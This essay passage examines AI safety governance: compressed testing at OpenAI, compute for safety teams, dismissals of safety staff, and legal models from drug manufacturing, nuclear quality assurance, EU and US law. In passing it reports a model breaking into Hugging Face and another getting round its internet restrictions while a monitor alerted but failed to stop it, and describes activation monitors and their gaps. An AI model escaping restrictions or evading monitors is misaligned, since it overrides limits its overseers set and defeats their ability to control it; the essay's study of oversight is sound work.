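The best-known complaints about testing time come from 2024 and 2025. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's staff had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, a model launched that May, into about a week. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The *Wall Street Journal* later put the time at nine days and reported that an analysis finished after the launch had found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI's published assessment rated persuasion as a borderline medium risk, a level at which its rules allowed release.

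In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days for testing that had once taken months. Some people testing the o3 model had less than a week. Testers had about six months for GPT-4 two years earlier, and one said they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and Heidecke said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

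OpenAI's answer is partly convincing. A developer can now run a thousand hacking exercises on a thousand copies of a model overnight. But a trial of whether a chatbot helps untrained volunteers make better plans for growing a virus still takes weeks, because the volunteers need that long. Automation also does little to find an ability that nobody has thought to write a test for, and such an ability seems to have been found two months into the testing of GPT-4.

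The *Financial Times* also raised a problem that counting the days of testing would not reveal. OpenAI had run some tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. The company said the versions were practically identical, which may well have been true. But a week of extra training can change how easily users talk a model out of a refusal, and the product team shouldn't be the only judge of whether a change is small. A sensible compromise is to start the slow tests early and repeat the quick ones on the exact version to be released.

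Developers also tend to schedule testing as if the model will pass. Suppose the tests take 15 working days and the team receives the final model 20 working days before the launch. If the team finds a serious fault on day 12 and engineers need five days to repair it, they finish on day 17. Repeating even half the tests takes until day 24 or 25, after the planned launch on day 20. The team must then ask for a delay or accept an untested repair. It would be safer to leave enough time to repair and retest the model once, and to announce the launch date only after the first results.

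Current practice is mixed, and no comparable count of days appears to be public for 2026 models. In a July memo, Mark Chen confirmed that release cycles had become much shorter. But OpenAI now runs its blocking alignment evaluations before a model is broadly used inside the company, so some testing happens well before launch. In late September it shelved a version of Astra after the model failed safety tests, which must have finished early enough to affect that launch (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

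The most recent insider testimony is less encouraging. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". A team this short of time can complete every required test but still be checking each model against last year's list of dangers, because it never gets round to updating the list.

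### Computing power for safety work

Safety researchers need chips to test models, train safer ones and study how they work. The research department needs the same chips to build the next model, and product teams need them to serve customers. A safety team with no chips of its own has to ask these departments to spare some whenever it wants to run a large experiment.

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The pledge did not include computing power it acquired later.

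The difference is large for a company that is growing fast. If a developer had 100,000 chips when it made the promise and has a million three years later, 20,000 chips would fall from 20% of the total to 2% without anyone breaking the promise. People could also disagree about whether the 20% was a share for each year or a total for all four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", which Lawfare quoted as evidence that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Also in May, *Fortune* reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that its compute allocation had never come near 20% and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

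Lawfare's conclusion may be too strong. Demand for ChatGPT was rising quickly, and chips lent to Superalignment could not serve paying customers. Executives who sincerely worried about catastrophe might still have refused each request to meet that week's demand. But the result for a safety team is the same whatever the executives believed. No one outside the company's management could enforce the promise, and OpenAI had published no way to measure whether it was keeping it.

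A separate 20% figure, from August 2026, refers to monitoring that OpenAI introduced after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a training run needs. Constantin described small detection programs that sample the model's internal activity at every token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on all models at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August it has also applied whenever Astra uses tools.

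| | Superalignment pledge, 2023 | Monitoring overhead, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the 20% measured | Computing power secured by July 2023 | The extra cost of each monitored run |
| What happens as the company grows | The share shrinks | The amount grows with the runs |
| Who could use it | A research team, for its own experiments | No one; it pays for one safeguard |
| How management could withhold it | Turn down a request | Run the model without compulsory monitoring |

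The new 20% is added to what the run itself needs, so a run that needs 10,000 chips now needs about 12,000, and monitoring uses one chip in six. That is still a serious expense, and attaching it to the run makes it much harder to take away. An executive who wanted the chips back would have to break a rule, whereas the Superalignment team could lose its chips if executives kept turning down its requests.

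But the chips used for monitoring aren't available for the safety team's own work, such as checking whether a filter survives a new kind of attack or repeating a test that gave a strange result. OpenAI could therefore spend far more on safety than it did in 2023 while its safety researchers still queued for computing time. Computing capacity for monitoring and for the safety team's work should be counted separately, and the team's share should be a percentage of current capacity, with priority over research in the weeks before a launch.

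The monitoring rule also depends on OpenAI judging a model's capabilities correctly, which it has already failed to do once. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what it could do. A rule that applies only above a certain level of capability will miss a model that staff wrongly place below that level. An alert also doesn't stop a model by itself. According to the Chinese technology outlet iFanr, OpenAI later reported that a model in training had got round its internet restrictions, and that the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically as designed. Someone on the safety team needs the authority to stop a run at any hour without first getting a research executive's agreement.

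### Reaching the board and keeping one's job

Directors can stop a launch only if they hear about the problem, so it matters whether safety staff may write to a director without asking their manager. A regular meeting between the head of safety and the SSC, with no other executives present, would be better still, because nobody would have to explain why they asked for one.

A dispute from 2024 illustrates the risk of going to the board without permission. OpenAI dismissed researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to a report in *The Information* summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Superalignment, later said that the company had formally warned him for sending some directors a memo about weak security, and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said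 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

A similar argument broke out in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing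 material.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three shared. Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team before leaving OpenAI that summer, wrote that whether such a damaging step was justified depended crucially on the kind of information shared. Companies do sometimes have to dismiss people who are careless with valuable secrets. But safety staff handle secrets and talk to outsiders as part of their work, so a strict policy on sensitive information gives management a plausible reason to dismiss almost any of them. Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS left the same uncertainty.

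Two rules would make staff less afraid to speak freely. The company could give them a written list of what they may show to named outside evaluators, so that nobody has to guess. It could also require independent directors to review the dismissal of any safety employee before it takes effect. If the directors upheld a dismissal, colleagues would have better grounds for believing that the reason was genuine. At OpenAI, the three researchers wrote to the company's oversight groups after they had been dismissed, when a review could do much less for them. They warned that the company's messages about the affair had discouraged others from speaking freely.

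Their letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI announced the first of these on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under protocols that cover discussions with employees, the handling of disputes and the publication of results. An employee nervous about writing to a director may find it easier to answer an assessor's question. It would help to know whether managers can find out who said what.

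Robinson's case is different because he resigned, and his published complaint is mainly about pace and culture, not punishment for dissent. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI where, according to iFanr, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He argued that OpenAI releases products and then looks for problems and repairs them, which guarantees regular failures, and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

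OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He said it was also strengthening security, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving monitoring. His reply answers the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but it doesn't really address Robinson's point that the people writing the rules were too busy with launches to improve them.

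Robinson conceded that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for changes. He might have had an ally in Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had joined the board a few weeks earlier. Robinson's essay quoted Christiano's view that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. A sympathetic director is useful to a safety team only if its members can contact that director early enough to influence a launch.

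### Relying on the product team's goodwill

Most of the evidence so far comes from one company and from people in a dispute with it, but interviews with staff doing related work elsewhere suggest that the problem is wider. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development. Their companies had published principles that had little connection with product teams' daily work.

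The researchers found that product launches took priority over ethics, and that managers rewarded progress on numerical targets, which ethics work seldom improved. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. A fairness specialist might spend six months persuading a product manager to test a hiring tool for bias, then have to start again when the manager moved to another team. Because the specialist had no right to insist on the test, raising a problem became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

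For *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees, all software engineers, in several kinds of organisation. They found that even fairly powerful engineers often could not get their concerns resolved, because of company incentives or their own insecure position. This matters for safety teams because an engineer in the product group is often the first to notice that a model is behaving oddly.

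Neither study was about teams that test for catastrophic risks. Those teams now have published frameworks, better pay and more attention from directors than ethics staff had in 2023. People who volunteer for interviews about obstacles may also have faced more obstacles than their colleagues. Still, the findings about reorganisations fit OpenAI's recent history well. Newer evidence comes mostly from resignation essays, which are a poor substitute for interviews with current staff.

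One way to find out how much a safety team depends on goodwill is to ask one of its testers how they got access to the last model. If the release system sent it to them automatically, the team has a right to it, but a team that got it through a friend in engineering could lose access when the friend changes jobs.

### An internal audit department

Someone has to make these checks regularly, and the safety team can't do it alone because it is partly checking itself. Schuett, who had earlier applied the three lines model to AI developers, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* for a separate department. Internal auditors, whom large banks have employed for decades, check whether a company's risk management works. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and senior management does not direct their conclusions.

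Schuett argued that internal auditors could help an AI developer by finding safety procedures that don't work, giving directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. He presented the proposal as an obvious first step that might not be enough.

An auditor at an AI developer might pick five launches from the past year. For each one, the auditor would check how long before launch the safety team received the final model, and compare the first test results with those that reached the SAG. The auditor would also use the computing logs to count how many of the team's requests the research department had turned down, and would interview people who had left the team, without their former manager present. An auditor could do all of this without the technical expertise to tell whether a model can design a virus, but would need to hire a specialist to judge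 whether the virus test was a good one.

Six auditors at $400,000 a year each would cost $2.4 million, a little over 1% of the $200 million that a month's delay cost the imaginary developer, so cost is not a serious objection. A better objection is that auditors usually review a launch after it has happened. If they discover in November that the safety team had four days to test a model launched in June, the model has been in use for five months. They could reduce this problem by checking one or two important launches while the tests are still running. They would have to do this without becoming another team that approves releases, because then nobody would be left to audit the approval.

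Outside assessors do some of the same work as internal auditors. Anthropic pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, and OpenAI now has outside assessors on site. Management has a harder time intimidating outside assessors because they have other clients and can publish. But internal auditors see more of the company's daily life, and can notice between yearly reviews that the safety team has lost a third of its testers. Schuett favoured coordinating internal and external checks, which seems right.

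HBOS had all three lines of defence only on paper, so a developer's auditors need protection too. If the chief executive can replace the chief auditor or cut the audit budget, the audit department will be as dependent on the chief executive as the safety team is.

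## Making a refusal legally binding

A company can change almost any internal rule that protects its safety team, but not the law. Some staff departments can refuse because the law forbids the company to go ahead without their approval. A listed company's finance chief has this power a few times a year, when they must certify the accounts. In drug manufacturing, staff who earn no revenue have it over every batch.

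### Releasing a batch of medicine

American drug makers must have a quality control unit, a staff department that neither makes nor sells the drugs. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the unit authority to approve or reject every ingredient, container, label and finished product. The unit also approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's strength and purity, so a production manager can't get a bad batch approved by loosening the standard. The company must put the unit's responsibilities in writing and follow its own written procedures. It must also give the unit access to adequate laboratories for testing what it approves or rejects.

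If the unit rejects 50,000 bottles of cough syrup and the plant director ships them anyway, the director may have committed an offence. In most companies, a director who ignores a staff department breaks no law. But US law treats a drug as adulterated if the company broke the manufacturing rules in making it, even if the drug itself is fine, and selling an adulterated drug is a crime. Executives can be guilty without meaning any harm. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with rats in one of its warehouses, because he had the authority to correct the problem.

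European law gives the power to an individual, called the Qualified Person. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires this person to certify in a register that each batch meets the legal requirements. Suppose a factory in Belgium has made 200,000 blood pressure tablets. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the guideline on batch release, they go through these steps:

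1. The batch stays in quarantine, at the factory or at another approved site. Separate storage, labels or a computerised stock system keep it away from goods that are ready for sale.
2. A laboratory compares the tablets with the specification in the marketing authorisation, the licence that a regulator granted for the drug.
3. The Qualified Person makes sure that 21 conditions hold, such as complete records, audited factories and finished investigations. Other trained people can do this work, but the Qualified Person needs good reason to rely on them.
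4. If something unexpected happened, such as a mixer running too hot for ten minutes, staff investigate it and correct the cause. The Qualified Person may then certify the batch only if it meets the registered specifications and the effect on quality and safety is negligible.
5. The Qualified Person enters the certification in the register, which inspectors can consult for at least five years.
6. The warehouse moves the tablets into saleable stock.

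If the Qualified Person does nothing, the tablets stay in quarantine. A chief executive without the right qualifications can't sign instead, and neither can the board. The Qualified Person's agreement is required, and no superior can settle a dispute in the factory's favour. This is about as close as anyone inside a company can get to a veto without override. The Qualified Person's discretion is also limited, because they can't release a batch that fails its specification.

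The company can dismiss a Qualified Person who refuses too often, but, as with a finance chief, the successor has to sign the same statement. The company must always have at least one Qualified Person available, and national authorities can suspend one who neglects the job. A bigger loophole for small companies is that EU law allows a licence holder with the right qualifications to take on the role personally, so the owner of a small factory may be able to certify the factory's own tablets.

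An AI developer couldn't simply copy this arrangement, because the Qualified Person answers a narrower question than a safety team does. A regulator has already decided that the drug is safe enough to sell, and the Qualified Person certifies that each batch matches what the regulator approved. A new AI model has no approved version to match, so deciding whether to release it is more like approving a new drug, which governments have kept as their own decision.

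A narrow certificate would still be useful for AI. Before any model went live, a named release officer would have to certify that the company ran every test in its published framework on the version about to launch, and that the people deciding on the release saw the first results. The officer could sign or refuse without predicting a catastrophe, and an investigator could later check whether the statements were true. But the certificate would not settle whether the model is safe enough to release.

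### Quality staff whom their companies bypassed

A company's procedures can leave out a power to reject that the law grants. An inspection finding published by FDAnews described a maker of lidocaine cream, a local anaesthetic, whose written procedure on quality responsibilities omitted the quality unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had both approved the manufacturing and quality control records for batch 5994 and released it, so nobody independent had checked the batch before release.

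The rule did give the inspectors two definite things to look for, a missing sentence in a procedure and the wrong person's approval on a batch. An inspector visiting an AI developer would find it much harder to show that a chief executive had paid too little attention to a safety team's advice. But the inspectors at the cream factory found the breach only after the release, and finding a breach that late would be a serious limitation for a model with public weights.

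In 2002 GlaxoSmithKline sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to help fix its factory at Cidra, in Puerto Rico, after American regulators had criticised it. Eckard said that she urged her superiors to stop shipments and that they refused. The company dismissed her in 2003, and she sued on the government's behalf. In 2010 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $750 million, a subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs, and Eckard received about $96 million as her share.

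Eckard wanted shipments stopped but could only recommend it. The factory's quality unit had the legal authority to reject any batch but did not use it enough, and the drugs kept leaving. It took a whistleblower with a large financial reward to hold the company to account, eight years after her warning. That is far too slow to stop a release, but an executive who knows about the $750 million may be more careful with the next warning.

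### Independence from cost and schedule at nuclear plants

American nuclear rules concentrate on the independence of the people who check the work. Appendix B to part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires that quality assurance staff, who inspect and audit work that affects safety, have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions have been carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

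If an inspector finds cracked welds in a cooling pipe three weeks before a reactor is due to start, for example, the inspector should not have to report them to a manager who will lose a bonus if the start is delayed. The rule lets the company decide which level of management is high enough, and the word "sufficient" leaves room for argument. But a regulator can ask whether the level is high enough and, if it isn't, treat that as a breach before anything has gone wrong.

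Appendix B's description of these powers does not spell out a right to stop work, but the industry standard NQA-1 comes closer. According to the text reproduced by EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, quality staff must be free to ensure that further processing, delivery, installation or use stays under control until someone has properly dealt with a defect. In practice, the inspector can put a hold on the pipe, and engineers then decide whether to replace it, repair it or justify using it as is.

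This division of labour would suit a safety team. A tester who finds that a model helps with a cyberattack could place a hold on it without proving that the release would be a mistake. Removing the hold would require a written technical reason from someone qualified to give one, and customer demand would not count.

Nuclear quality staff have also needed outside help. At the Zimmer plant in Ohio, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found false quality records and harassment of inspectors, and proposed a $200,000 fine in 1981. A year later it ordered a halt to safety-related construction. In 1984 the owners decided to convert the nearly finished plant to coal. The fine was trivial compared with the cost of a power station, but the halt was expensive, and a utility that had watched Zimmer fail had a strong financial reason to listen to its own inspectors.

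### The EU code of practice on safety staff

The closest AI equivalent to the nuclear rule is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the code is the simplest way to show that they have done so.

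The code asks signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. A developer can be confident of meeting this requirement if it divides the work as follows:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives in charge of research and product development are responsible for managing the risks that their work creates.
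- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or product development.
- An internal auditor or equivalent checks whether the arrangements are adequate and reports to the board or independent body.

The ban on combining monitoring with research is in tension with OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research. OpenAI could still comply by giving the monitoring job to a different executive, or by convincing regulators that another arrangement works as well. If it chose a different executive, it would matter whether that person had any staff who could test a model.

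Under the code, management should monitor whether people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. The code sets no minimum share, so a safety team couldn't use it to claim 20% of the company's chips, but could use it to ask for a written explanation of why the team's allocation is appropriate. The code also calls on companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk, and to give those who assess risk the independence and incentives to judge it without bias.

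Signatories to the code agree not to release a model unless its systemic risks are acceptable, but they set the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, and the code doesn't give the chief risk officer or any other employee a personal right to refuse. The European Commission has the legally binding power to refuse. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers since August 2026.

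For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. A one-in-four chance of that fine is an expected loss of $150 million, which is more than the $140 million the imaginary developer stood to gain by overriding its safety team. But the Commission would have to be willing to impose the fine, and companies will know more about that after the first few cases.

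### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

No American state law gives a safety officer the power to refuse a release. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report what goes wrong. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the US government has opposed state regulation.

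California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, how they review safeguards when deciding on a release, and what internal governance they use to make sure staff follow these procedures. The law lets each company choose its form of internal governance, which could be a powerful safety officer or a committee that meets twice a year.

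SB 53 also requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. Unlike the law that Eckard used, SB 53 does not give whistleblowers a share of any penalty.

A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can therefore make its safety team's veto legally enforceable by writing it into the framework. If the framework said that no model may launch without the safety lead's written approval, launching without it would break state law as well as company policy. The company could later delete that sentence, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons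 within 30 days.

The penalty is too small to deter an expensive override, so the publicity would probably matter more. Unfortunately, the law also gives a company's lawyers good reason to replace "must" with "may", because the attorney general can enforce every firm promise in a framework. A safety lead who wants a veto in the published framework can expect more resistance from the legal department than from the engineers.

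The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Under that ban, a safety lead could have told the chief executive that a launch was illegal, which is harder to ignore than a warning that it is unwise. The final version dropped the ban and moved much closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

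The duty to report incidents gives safety staff some leverage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states' definitions of a critical safety incident include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A safety lead who sees this can point out that the company must report it to the state, even if the head of product objects. But the duty applies only to incidents, and a model that performs alarmingly well on a test may not have caused one.

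Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside check. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Like internal auditors, the independent ones would usually discover a skipped signature only after the launch.

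Congress could override the three state laws. A June 2026 draft bill, the Great American AI Act, contained language that might have displaced them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The main bills members of Congress put forward later that year would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Bills that would let the government block a release

By early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who tests a model and whether its release has to wait for approval.

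| Bill | Who tests the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Set binding standards; block a release that looks unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Withhold the approval that every advanced model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |

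Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. Testing before internal use is important because a veto that covers only public releases doesn't stop a company from using a dangerous model to build the next one.

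The draft would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and to require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They mainly object that most provisions would take 18 months to start, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. A developer that makes a dozen important releases a year could make 18 in that time.

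Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system under which a model could not be released until the government approved it. In September, Schiff had also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

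Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), her office's summary of the original July version, lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Daily penalties are much more serious than a single fine of the same size, but if overriding a safety team were a violation, the imaginary developer could still sell its model for 140 days before the penalties used up its $140 million gain.

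The difference between blocking and licensing matters most when the agency is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a legislative blueprint from OpenAI, warned that a government gate binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. An overworked agency that has to object to stop a release may let dangerous models through, while one that has to approve every release will delay harmless models and face pressure from companies to approve them faster. The institute also argued that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Private assessors whom developers chose and paid would also share the weakness of financial auditors, who are chosen and paid by the companies they audit.

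The executive branch already does something similar without a statute. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An unpublished framework is a weak basis for a safety team's refusal, because staff can't cite a rule they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials held a model back for safety or for political reasons.

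### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive has also asked for outside control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Although he opposes a general pause, he proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

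David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by creating costs that smaller rivals can't afford. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's earlier essay in September, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up, so Sacks's suspicion is reasonable.

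The details of the plan only partly support the charge. Having evaluators inside the company would be a heavy burden for a start-up with 40 employees, but the state laws already limit their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a federal law could do the same. A compulsory wait would also delay the leading developer, which could help its rivals catch up.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is better evidence for Sacks's view. *Politico* published the leaked text in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Hashim wants stricter regulation and Sacks objects to Amodei's plan for it, but both think Anthropic's proposals serve Anthropic. Amodei's November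 plan goes further than the leaked draft as Hashim describes it, so the sensible test is which bill text the company supports when Congress votes.

Other advocates want the government, not AI companies, to set binding standards. In September, the advocacy group ARI and other organisations asked Senate leaders for this and for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). This would address the concern about capture only if the agency has enough expertise of its own. An agency that depends on developers to explain their models may end up adopting the developers' standards.

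NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that audits and data-sharing in the June federal draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An evaluator inside a developer would see information that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would pay a great deal for. But government examiners have worked inside the largest American banks for decades under secrecy rules, so this risk seems to be a reason to screen and supervise evaluators carefully rather than do without them.

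A government with the power to block a release may also fail to use it, just as HBOS's regulator failed to make the bank strengthen its risk department. A developer's own safety team would therefore still matter. A chief executive would gain less by overruling the team if government evaluators were likely to find the same fault and stop the launch anyway. But the head of product might treat government approval as the end of the discussion, even when the team was worried about something the government had not tested. A bill could reduce that danger by requiring the company to send the evaluators its safety team's written recommendation, including any refusal, before each launch.

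## Making product and research leaders answer for safety

A developer could avoid much of the argument over vetoes by making the people who build and sell a model responsible for its safety. The head of product would have to show that a model was safe enough to launch, just as they have to show that customers want it, and would lose pay or their job if it proved dangerous. The company would still have a safety team, but it would help the builders rather than block releases.

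Most companies handle most dangers this way. At the dishwasher company, the engineer who designs the door has to make sure it doesn't leak, and the inspectors mostly check that the factory built it as designed.

### Knowledge, speed and blame

The people who trained a model know what data went into it, which early tests went badly and which results puzzled them. A safety team that receives the model three weeks before launch has to rediscover much of this. The builders can also fix problems while they are still easy to fix. By launch week, the safety team can only ask for a filter.

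The people building a system can also make safety decisions faster. A research group may change its training setup several times a day, and no separate team could approve every change without halting the work.

A safety team's sign-off also gives the people who built a model someone else to blame. If something goes wrong, the head of product can point to the signature. Engineers may come to see danger as another department's business and hand over models they haven't checked properly.

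Toyota's factories are the best-known success of this approach. An assembly worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, and the line stops unless a team leader can fix the problem within moments. The worker makes the product, which shows that the power to stop work doesn't have to belong to a staff department. But a badly fitted door is easy to see, and stopping the line usually delays production by only minutes. An engineer who stops a model launch may cost the company a month's sales over a danger that colleagues think is imaginary.

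Elon Musk defended a version of line ownership in February 2026, after former employees of his AI company, xAI, criticised its safety work. He wrote that safety was everyone's job there, not the job of a department without power. Many advisory safety teams do lack power, but one former employee had told *The Verge* that safety was a dead organisation at xAI. In January, the company had restricted its Grok chatbot's image tool after users made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, including children.

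The former employees were anonymous, so their account alone can't establish how xAI worked. The weakness in Musk's argument is that it makes everyone responsible for safety. If 300 engineers share that responsibility, each can assume that someone else has run the test. xAI's own risk framework improves on Musk's idea by naming risk owners.

### One release through builders, checkers and auditors

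The three lines model is the usual way to make builders responsible while having others check them. In the version Schuett applied to AI developers, the builders provide the product and manage its risks. The checkers provide expertise, monitor how the builders handle those risks and challenge them when they do it badly. Auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board. Builders and checkers both belong to management, and only the auditors are independent of it.

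The model probably dates from around 2000 and became popular after the financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI research labs followed it, although the big companies already had internal auditors.

Suppose a developer is preparing a model that can operate a computer by itself, and the main worry is that criminals will use it to break into company networks.

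In January the research lead enters this danger in the project's risk register, a running list of what could go wrong and who is dealing with it. The team removes some hacking material from the training data, tests the model and builds a filter. The lead answers to the executive in charge of research, who is ultimately responsible for the risk and tells the board how much of it remains.

In April the checkers, who work for a chief risk officer, review the results. A security specialist notices that the builders used year-old hacking exercises and asks for new ones, which show the model to be much more dangerous than the old ones had. A lawyer explains which incidents the company would have to report to California. The chief risk officer tells the research executive, the chief executive and the board's risk committee that the filter is too weak.

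In June, after the launch, an internal auditor compares the dates and finds that the checkers had the final version for only four days. The board's audit committee hears about it in July.

The model doesn't specify what happens in May, between the warning and the launch. Checkers "challenge" builders, but the power to challenge doesn't include the right to hold the release, so the chief risk officer can't stop it. If the research executive decides the filter is good enough, the launch goes ahead unless the chief executive or the board steps in. A company that wants the chief risk officer to have a veto must add that power to the model.

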